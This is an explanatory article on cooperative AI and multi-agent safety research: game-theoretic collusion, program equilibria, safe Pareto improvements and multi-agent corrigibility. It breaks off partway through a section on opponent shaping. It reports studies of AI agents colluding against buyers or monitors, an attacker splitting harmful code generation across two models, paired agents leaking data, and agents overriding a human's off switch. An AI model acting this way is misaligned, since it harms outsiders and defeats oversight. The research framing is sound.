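# Cooperation Research and Failure Prevention in Multi-Agent AI Systems

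## What the two kinds of research study and where they came from

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that affect one another, either by exchanging messages or by changing something they share, such as a market, a road or a codebase. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Today it is usually a language model with tools, such as a web browser and a payment account. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Sometimes one principal runs a team of agents, as a company might on a software project. Other times, agents with different principals interact, as when a customer's shopping assistant haggles with a shop's sales agent.

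Two bodies of research study multi-agent AI systems. Cooperation research, which its practitioners usually call cooperative AI, aims to get agents to reach jointly better outcomes. Failure-prevention research, or multi-agent safety, aims to stop harm arising from the interaction of agents. For many problems the two involve the same work, but they differ when agents cooperate successfully in a way that harms someone else.

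### Two sellers and their buyers

Both kinds of research take their basic vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. A game has players, a set of strategies available to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does, in money or otherwise, under each combination of strategies.

Suppose two sellers of the same product each choose a high or low price without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is seller A's payoff and the second is seller B's.

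| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A charges the high price | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A charges the low price | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B charges the high price, A earns 5 by undercutting and 3 by matching. If B charges the low price, A earns 1 by matching and nothing by staying high. The low price is better for A either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both charge the low price and earn 1 each. That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Intro to Multi-Agent Safety* explains that researchers rely on equilibria to predict behaviour because every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomise, and agents that reach one have no incentive to leave it.

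An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. Both sellers would rather earn 3 than 1. Their game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (here, by undercutting), but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Taking turns undercutting would earn the sellers a combined 5 per round, less than the 6 they would earn by both keeping prices high.

So far we have counted only the sellers' gains. Suppose the buyers together gain 4 when both prices are high and 10 when both are low.

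| | Sellers together | Buyers | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both prices high | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Both prices low | 2 | 10 | 12 |

If we count only the sellers' payoffs, high prices yield a total of 6 and low prices a total of 2, so a researcher who taught two pricing agents to keep prices high would have solved a social dilemma. When the buyers' payoffs are included, high prices yield 10 and low prices 12, and the researcher has built a cartel, although the agents' behavior is the same. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms outsiders or goes against what their principals intended, so nobody can tell it from welcome cooperation by looking only at the agents' own payoffs. Economists have since run similar games with real pricing algorithms.

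Adding up payoffs assumes that a point to a buyer is worth as much as a point to a seller. A weaker test, which doesn't need this assumption, is whether an outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If only the sellers count, low prices fail this test because both sellers could have had 3. If the buyers count too, low prices pass because a move to high prices would reduce the buyers' payoff by 6. High prices also pass, so the test doesn't show which is better, and somebody has to decide whose gains matter or what the market is for.

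The sellers are in a mixed-motive setting, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a common-interest setting, whatever is good for one agent is good for all of them. A team with a single principal comes closest to this. Even then the agents can fail, because there may be several good plans that do not fit together. For example, driving on the left or on the right is safe only if everyone picks the same side. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, demonstrated this by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions,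 the result shows that such failures can happen between agents with no conflict of interest, but not how common they are.

Games of pure conflict, such as chess, are at the opposite extreme from games of common interest, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two-player games with two strategies each take 144 distinct forms when classified only by how each player ranks the outcomes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the overwhelming majority of these forms contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with a third player, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces, even if only against the third. The buyers in the example are such a third player.

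### Cooperation research

The count of games was part of an argument about what AI researchers should work on. By 2020 the celebrated results in multi-agent learning were victories at Go, poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, thought the field focused too much on rivalry. They found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Sorting the papers by keyword, as they did, is crude, but the gap is wide.

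Computer scientists had studied cooperation among machines for decades, including automated negotiation, auctions and joint planning, and Kraus had argued in 1997 for more attention to mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues proposed gathering this scattered work around the single problem of how to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They named four capabilities that this requires and illustrated them with self-driving cars.

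The first capability is understanding other agents' beliefs, aims and abilities. A car, for example, needs to work out whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. The second is communication, such as an urgent and precise warning to the cars behind about debris on the road. The third is commitment, which matters when a promise would make a gain possible. For example, car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and car B would make room if it could be sure that A would move on rather than stay in front of it. If A cannot bind itself to moving on, both may lose. The fourth is institutions, which include norms, laws and measures such as congestion charges, and belong to the population of drivers more than to any one car.

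Researchers can approach problems of cooperation from the individual perspective, studying how one agent can achieve its goals among others, or from the planner perspective, studying which rules would make a whole population better off. In both cases, Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' preferences as given. They largely leave to others the problem of alignment, which is whether a machine's preferences match those of its principal. They focus on what happens between several principals whose preferences all deserve some weight.

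The founding paper also contains the main objection to the programme. Cooperative skill can harm those whom the cooperators leave out, and the paper's examples include criminals with good reputation systems and colluding bidders and price-setters. An agent that understands others well can also find their weak points, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Coercion is hard to eliminate from cooperation because cooperation often survives only where somebody punishes defectors.

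Dafoe and colleagues answered with the hypothesis that large and widely spread gains in cooperative competence tend, on the whole, to make people better off. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and harms others only through side effects. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they point to history, where larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states.

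The first of these arguments is probably the weakest. In the sellers' game, the sellers gain 4 directly and the buyers lose 6 as a side effect, and the definition of cooperation allows such cases. The paper's case depends mostly on the condition that the skill is widely spread. If buyers could organise as well as the sellers, they might bargain for low prices and could use their gain of 6 to compensate the sellers for losing 4. The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether AI will spread the skill that evenly.

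Funding followed the agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a founding commitment of $15 million, supports research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. In the essay *Cooperative AI* (2024), a member of the foundation's staff reported finding no single definition of the field that people in it agreed on. The essay's preferred definition of cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. Social welfare includes the welfare of the buyers, at least on paper, but an experiment that records only the players' scores doesn't measure it.

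### Failure-prevention research

The second programme grew out of AI safety research, which usually studied single systems. A familiar worry in that field is over-optimisation, in which a system is given a measurable proxy for its designers' goal and optimises it so hard that the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, asked how this problem changes when several systems optimise at once, and complained that safety researchers had paid little attention to the multi-system case.

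One of Manheim's models shows how individually harmless actions can add up to harm. Each agent controls one quantity, x, and sees only its own. The agents share a goal whose value depends on S, the sum of their quantities. The goal is worth a + S as long as S stays at or below a threshold T, and a − S once S passes it. Suppose there are four agents, a is 0 and T is 10. If each agent sets x to 2, the sum is 8 and the goal is worth 8. If each raises x to 3, each agent sees its own quantity improve, but the sum is 12 and the goal is worth −12. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions, each of which sees only its local stock until the whole population collapses.

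He calls that pattern accidental steering and lists four more. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash, for instance by putting so much into winning a resource that they have little left for using it. In adversarial optimisation, one agent exploits gaps in another's model of the world. In input spoofing and filtering, one agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence from it. In goal co-option, one agent tampers directly with the computer or reward function another depends on.

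Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as an agent damaging its own outcome because of what other agents do. By this definition, two sellers who keep prices high have not failed. Early failure-prevention research could therefore overlook the harm to buyers as easily as cooperation research could.

In 2020, Jesse Clifton wrote a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering. The centre thinks threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of such suffering. The agenda is about what Clifton calls cooperation failures, which include destructive conflict, coercion and lasting social dilemmas. In one example, two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose c by fighting. War is then worth pd − c to the first country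 and (1 − p)d − c to the second. If both trust a simulator that estimates the first country's chance of winning as p, they can award the territory by a random draw with the same odds and each avoid losing c. But the loser of the draw may fight anyway, and both countries have reasons to misstate their strength beforehand. Much of the agenda therefore concerns credible commitment and private information, which are also central topics of cooperation research. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* later described making AI systems more cooperative as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risks that concern the centre.

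Some people in AI safety were not persuaded. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, an essay that separates the arguments about interacting AI systems, objects that there had been "little compelling explanation" of why many aligned AIs together might do catastrophic harm. Hammond and colleagues partly answered this objection in a 2025 report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sets out specific mechanisms and supports them with real events, earlier studies and a few new experiments. The report describes its examples as more modest in scale than the catastrophes in earlier work, so they make the mechanisms credible but leave the question of catastrophe largely unresolved.

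The report classifies failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how their goals relate, which gives three failure modes. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, like the two drivers. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, and Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly for any mixed-motive outcome off the Pareto frontier, from a war to a depleted fishery. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The standard example is collusion in markets, but the report gives as much weight to safety schemes in which one AI system checks another, since these fail if the two work together.

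Of the three modes, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because they stem from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

Alongside the failure modes stand seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to one or more of them:

- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which can lead to deception or to a breakdown in bargaining.
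- Network effects: a small change in the agents or in the links between them can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and competition among those who deploy agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss out on mutual gains.
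- Emergent agency: a group can have goals or abilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: many interacting agents give attackers new methods and new targets.

The report leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system, including alignment failures. It argues that alignment is not enough. For example, if each of the two sellers uses a pricing agent that faithfully pursues that seller's profit, the agents may end up at 1 each, which neither seller wanted. If the agents reach 3 each instead, both sellers are content but the buyers are worse off.

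In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that security is not compositional, meaning that a group of agents can be insecure even when each agent is secure on its own. An experiment by Jones and co-workers, which Hammond and colleagues describe, gives this claim some support. An attacker who wanted vulnerable computer code succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time with either of two language models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by sending the hard but innocent steps to the more capable model and the harmful steps to the weaker, more compliant one. However, a human adversary divided the work, so the experiment is evidence about misuse and does not show that agents left to themselves would combine in the same way.

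### One field or two

People who work on these problems disagree about whether they belong to cooperative AI or to security. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course *What is Cooperative AI?* defines the field to include the risks of multi-agent interaction, and *Cooperative AI*, written by a member of the foundation's staff, notes that the study of collusion often counts as part of the field too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues place the same problems within security. They trace multi-agent security to a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and treat the report by Hammond and colleagues as an early overview of it, although that report lists security as one of seven risk factors.

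Many of the same people work on both kinds of research. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson co-wrote both the 2020 agenda and the 2025 report, and Clifton also contributed to the report. Funders have also brought the two together. In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org in a call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which cites Manheim, Clifton and the founders of cooperative AI as shared predecessors. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the funding as up to $10 million. The priorities are realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, oversight of deployed agents, and infrastructure for identity and for commitment, which was one of the four capabilities in the 2020 agenda.

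The distinction remains useful because researchers in the two programmes tend to measure different things.

| | Cooperation research | Failure-prevention research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Agents that reach jointly better outcomes | Less harm from the interaction of agents |
| Measure of success | Joint payoff, compared with what the agents get when they defect | How rarely and how mildly the system fails, including under attack |
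| Unit assessed | An agent with its partners, or the players in a game | The whole system, with its connections, its surroundings and the people it affects |
| Usual methods | Game theory, training in simulated worlds, design of rules and institutions | Case studies, threat models, adversarial tests, monitoring |
| Typical blind spot | Outsiders who pay for the agents' success | Gains that agents lose by not cooperating |

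These are tendencies, and plenty of work fits neither column neatly. Clifton, for example, pursued the aim in the right column with the methods in the left. A planner who counts everyone affected need not overlook outsiders. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge the blind spot in the right column, saying that they "almost entirely neglect" the benefits of multi-agent systems. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues face a further difficulty because they deliberately describe threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet observed. Such a catalogue can guide a defender without indicating how often any of the threats will occur.

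## What theory proves about cooperation and about the safety of groups

### When repetition sustains cooperation

The two sellers end up with 1 each because they set prices only once. If they set prices every week, each can base its price on what the other did before. Under a strategy called grim trigger, a seller charges the high price until either seller undercuts, then charges the low price forever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach this strategy with the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) in *Discounted Repeated Games*.

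Whether the strategy works depends on how much the sellers care about later weeks. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 by which a seller multiplies a payoff for each week of waiting. A seller who keeps to the high price earns 3 every week, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A seller who undercuts earns 5 now and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

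δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* treats δ as the probability that another round follows, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), and cooperation requires this to be at least two. The threat to punish is credible because once both sellers charge the low price, neither gains by raising its price alone. But cooperation would collapse if the sellers knew which week was the last. Nobody can punish undercutting in the last week, so both sellers would undercut then. They would then have no future cooperation to lose by undercutting the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

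Repetition can support other arrangements besides high prices. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold it down. For each seller this is 1. The folk theorem states that, if the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give every player more than its threat point. Jackson and colleagues use grim trigger in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* to prove a simpler version, in which patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some equilibrium of the single round.

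The theorem therefore allows lopsided deals. Suppose the sellers agree that A may undercut every second week while B keeps its price high. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, which is still better for B than a permanent price war. The same comparison for each kind of week shows that grim trigger sustains this deal once δ reaches about 0.84. Low prices every week are also an equilibrium at any δ.

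The theorem also covers price cartels. *Repeated Games* presents the example as two firms that can bid high or low. The derivation leaves out the buyers, who lose 6 in every week of high prices, and anything that makes good cooperation easier to sustain also makes a cartel easier to sustain. Suppose a price cut stays secret for one extra week. The undercutter then earns 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A platform that published every agent's past moves immediately would bring the threshold back down, which would help agents share out repair work but would also help them fix prices.

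### Commitment through readable code

Strangers who deal with each other once cannot use grim trigger, but computer programs have another option, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The idea rests on von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can inspect. With the sellers' payoffs it works as follows:

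1. Each seller submits the program "If the other program is identical to this one, charge the high price; otherwise charge the low price."
2. A computer gives each program the text of the other.
3. The texts match, so both programs charge the high price and each seller earns 3.
4. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program charges the low price. A can then earn at most 1, so A has no reason to switch.

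Such a pair of programs is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games. Any payoffs that the players can produce by randomising independently, and that give each player at least its threat point, arise in some program equilibrium. The theorem doesn't require repetition or patience, so two sellers who compete only once can form a cartel. They can also settle on very unequal terms. For example, a suitable pair of programs creates an equilibrium in which B always charges the high price and A undercuts with probability two-thirds, giving A an expected payoff of about 4.3 and B an expected payoff of 1.

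The identical-text test is fragile. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one extra space breaks it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" also breaks it, even though the policy is the same. Two programmers who wanted to cooperate but had not agreed on the exact text would each get a payoff of 1.

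In later work, programs predict the opponent's behaviour instead of comparing program texts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on, but if ε = 0.05, each layer has a 5 per cent chance of stopping with "cooperate". The chain ends after 20 layers on average and the answer passes back up, so both cooperate. A seller who submits "always charge the low price" against this program earns 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, well below the 3 each seller earns when both cooperate.

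Another family of programs cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that such proofs may be impossible when the opponent is a large neural network, whereas anyone with a copy of the network can simulate it by running it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that a simulating program and a proving program cooperate with each other in equilibrium, so the people who write the programs need not agree on a method.

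With three players, simulation may never finish. A program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, and each of those starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation remain. This gives them a folk theorem for any number of players. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulating programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Oesterheld told Filan that "robust" remains an intuitive notion here, without a formal definition like that of Nash equilibrium.

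### Making conflict cheaper without settling who wins

The power to commit can also cause conflict. If two agents each bind themselves to demand 60 per cent of a resource before checking what the other has done, neither can back down. Folk theorems are little help here, because they show that many divisions are stable but not which one the players should choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players may be unable to agree even on whether a proposed deal is an improvement, since each may expect to win without it.

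*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to avoid this disagreement in some games. In its main example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to act for it. Each representative chooses whether to demand the desert or yield, and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country loses 3 units of utility.

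Before the representatives choose, the countries agree to give them new instructions. The representatives must not raise armies, and they must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones, since otherwise the unarmed country would be exposed. The representatives now face a game with the same structure and numbers as before, so they should play it the same way. The outcomes for the countries themselves differ in one row.

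| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves no player worse off, however the representatives would have played, so the countries don't need to know the probability of war to see that they should sign. Whoever would have won the desert still wins it. Suppose each representative demands with probability one-quarter, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium. War then has a probability of 1 in 16, and the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

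The argument assumes that the representatives never choose a strategy when another would do better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that they will find a particular equilibrium. It is more doubtful, at least for AI agents, that the representatives will follow the instruction to treat a harmless clash as a disaster. A representative that acted on the true payoffs would demand the desert more often, and a country that would have won 2 by default might end up with 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest rewarding the representatives according to the altered payoffs, which works only as well as the rewards control what they do.

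Not every game has a safe Pareto improvement, and finding one is NP-complete in the basic setting, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make improvements possible in more games by letting players also promise payments. In one of their examples, a variant of the game of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash by default and 2 under the agreement, while a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1. In their computer experiments on randomly generated games, payments made improvements more frequent and larger. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds a similar idea into the players' programs, which keep their original demands but switch to an outcome that is better for both players if those demands clash.

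"Safe" here means safe for the players. When two sellers fail to agree, the costly conflict is a price war, which benefits their customers.

### Safe agents that form an unsafe group

Failure-prevention theory is largely about whether testing a group's members can show that the group is safe. A property is compositional if a group has it whenever each of its members has it. Being light enough for a bridge is not compositional, because ten lorries that could each cross alone may break it together. One unsafe group of individually safe agents proves that safety is not compositional, but we can't infer from it how many groups fail.

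*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two harmless capabilities together unlock a forbidden one. For instance, one agent can read confidential customer records and another can send email outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about this pattern for decades. The paper formalises it for AI agents with tools and shows that checking a given group is computationally easy if we know which combinations of capabilities unlock which others. In practice, compiling that list is the hard part. Spera also found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such combinations are common, but it doesn't show that they are usually dangerous.

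In Spera's example the agents only have to pool their capabilities, whereas *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes a failure that comes from incentives. The paper is about corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by a human. It builds on an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and co-workers in which one agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. The agent shares the human's interests but does not know whether its action would be good or bad for the human. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as acting, because the human will block a harmful action.

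When the human can make mistakes, the agent has to weigh its uncertainty against the human's errors. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits for the human if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range, it is confident enough to act without asking, and below that range, it switches itself off.

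In another example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Each cell below gives the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

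| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are off. Both agents meet this definition, since each expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But if both are switched on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then launches too, because it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both agents override the manager. Each launches to prevent the manager from running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

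Each agent would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited, so by their own estimates they have made themselves worse off. In this case the loss of human control is also a failure to cooperate, so the two research programmes are studying the same problem. Tennenholtz's theorem implies that two programs that can read each other could keep both agents waiting. Agrawal and colleagues are more cautious, saying that commitments and communication could either ease such failures or make them worse.

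Individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group, however many there are, if the value of their actions together is exactly the sum of the actions' separate values. The other agents' contribution is then the same whether a given agent acts or waits, so it doesn't affect that agent's choice. But a small departure from this sum can break the result. Suppose one of two agents expects 0.4 from its own action, and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. When the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting.

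The model has a single overseer and two agents that choose simultaneously without communicating. The agents know each other's beliefs but do not revise their own, so each stays optimistic about its own campaign even though the other disagrees. The result also requires that the agents can override the off switch. The margins in the example are small, and the general theorem shows only that waiting together need not be the unique equilibrium, which is a weaker claim than the paper's headline. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining values, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two.

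Their definition is also demanding, because a single bad equilibrium makes a group incorrigible. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two national cyber-defence systems that get 6 each if both wait for human approval and 3 each if both act without waiting. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the group is incorrigible even though the systems might well settle on the good one.

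### How far the proofs reach

Except for Spera's result, which concerns only what agents are able to do, these proofs assume that agents have stable preferences and carry out their strategies without error. The theorems about cooperation also assume that the players know the payoffs. In the off-switch game, the agents can be unsure of the payoffs, but they hold precise beliefs about them and know each other's beliefs. Language-model agents do not reliably meet any of these conditions. Their principals usually describe a goal in words, without assigning numbers to outcomes, and rewording the instructions can change what an agent does. An agent may also lose its record of earlier rounds when a session ends.

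Small changes in assumptions can greatly change these results. If the reward for undercutting is 9 instead of the 5 that everyone assumed, the threshold for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If each seller accidentally charges the low price in 1 per cent of weeks, cooperation under grim trigger ends for good after about 50 weeks on average. Results about single agents are also sensitive to assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a related model in which an agent learns what a human wants, and shows that the agent can stop being corrigible if the game repeats, the human is irrational or feedback has a cost.

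This weakness matters more for theorems that guarantee something than for counterexamples. Under the folk theorem, a cooperative equilibrium exists, but unreliable agents may never reach it or may not stay in it. The proof that additive values preserve corrigibility may likewise fail for such agents. The advertising example still refutes the rule that corrigible agents form a corrigible group, because one counterexample is enough. Since the rule fails even for ideal agents, there is little reason to trust it for erratic ones.

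One serious objection is that agents in the off-switch game wait because they calculate that waiting gives them a higher payoff, whereas an agent that deferred to humans as a fixed rule would have no reason to pre-empt anyone. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes such a design, in which deference strictly outranks the task reward, and proves that it stays corrigible in a version of the off-switch game. The proof concerns one agent and does not show whether training can produce such a ranking.

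Theorists have several replies to the charge that their models are unrealistic. Oesterheld argued in the interview with Filan that program games can describe AI systems literally. For example, a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities could publish the system's code, but a human donor could not publish an equivalent. Cooper and colleagues add that the "program" might be a prompt that a language model interprets. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs for such games and found that the models reached approximate program equilibria. Their strategies included both cooperative and deceptive ones.

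Other replies change the theory to assume less about the agents. Safe Pareto improvements require no forecast of how the representatives will play, although the countries still have to know their own payoffs. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) drops the assumption that agents explicitly maximise a payoff. Its players choose prompts, so an equilibrium is a set of prompts. This fits language models better, but somebody still has to find out how each prompt changes behaviour.

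*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates two reasons why principals may do badly when AI agents act for them: the agents may have the wrong goals, or they may lack the skill to achieve good ones. It applies this distinction both to how well each agent serves its principal and to how well the agents work together. It shows that the resulting quantities can be estimated from data, but concludes that practical use will require better estimation methods.

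## Experiments with agents trained in simulated worlds

Researchers let agents learn by trial and error in simulated games to see whether they reach the cooperative equilibria that theory allows. In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to make rewarding actions more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at the same time, usually each for its own reward.

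The two sellers show how this can go wrong. Suppose A charges the high price with probability p, B does so with probability q, and neither looks at past prices. A's expected payoff is then 1 + 4q − p − pq. Raising p changes this payoff at a rate of −(1 + q), which is negative whatever B does, so A learns to charge the high price less often. B learns the same, and both end up with a payoff of 1. A would gain a lot if q rose, but A's learning adjusts only p.

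A's problem also changes while A is learning. Undercutting earns A an average of 4.6 when q is 0.9 but only 1.4 once q drops to 0.1, so A's early experience soon becomes outdated. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Standard learning methods assume a fixed environment, so they often fail when other agents are learning too.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Each seller cooperates or defects by choosing one price, but in most real dilemmas cooperation is a course of behaviour that agents first have to learn. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, proposed a way to find dilemmas in such settings. They sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other and record the average total rewards. These averages are R for each agent if both cooperate, P for each if both defect,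 S for a lone cooperator and T for a lone defector. The world is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The sellers' payoffs (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 5) meet all these conditions, with both greed and fear.

In a simulated world called Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the rival for a while. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often in versions of Gathering where apples grew back slowly or removal lasted longer. In another world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a wolf earns more from a catch if its partner is nearby.

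Gathering and Wolfpack can both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game the sellers play, but larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the harder skill is hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. More capable learners may therefore get better at whichever behaviour is difficult, whether or not it is cooperative. This fits Hammond and colleagues' later expectation that more capable agents will miscoordinate less but not necessarily have less conflict.

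In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily, whereas under grim trigger patience supports cooperation. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. The agents never found the threats that would sustain cooperation, so the result doesn't contradict the folk theorem.

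### Shaping how a partner learns

If ordinary learners drift towards defection, one remedy is to make each agent take account of how its partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced this idea, now known as opponent shaping, with a method called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, written ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the value V₁ will have after the partner's next learning step, which it predicts to be η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the partner's steps. With α as the size of the agent's own steps, the rule is approximately

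θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

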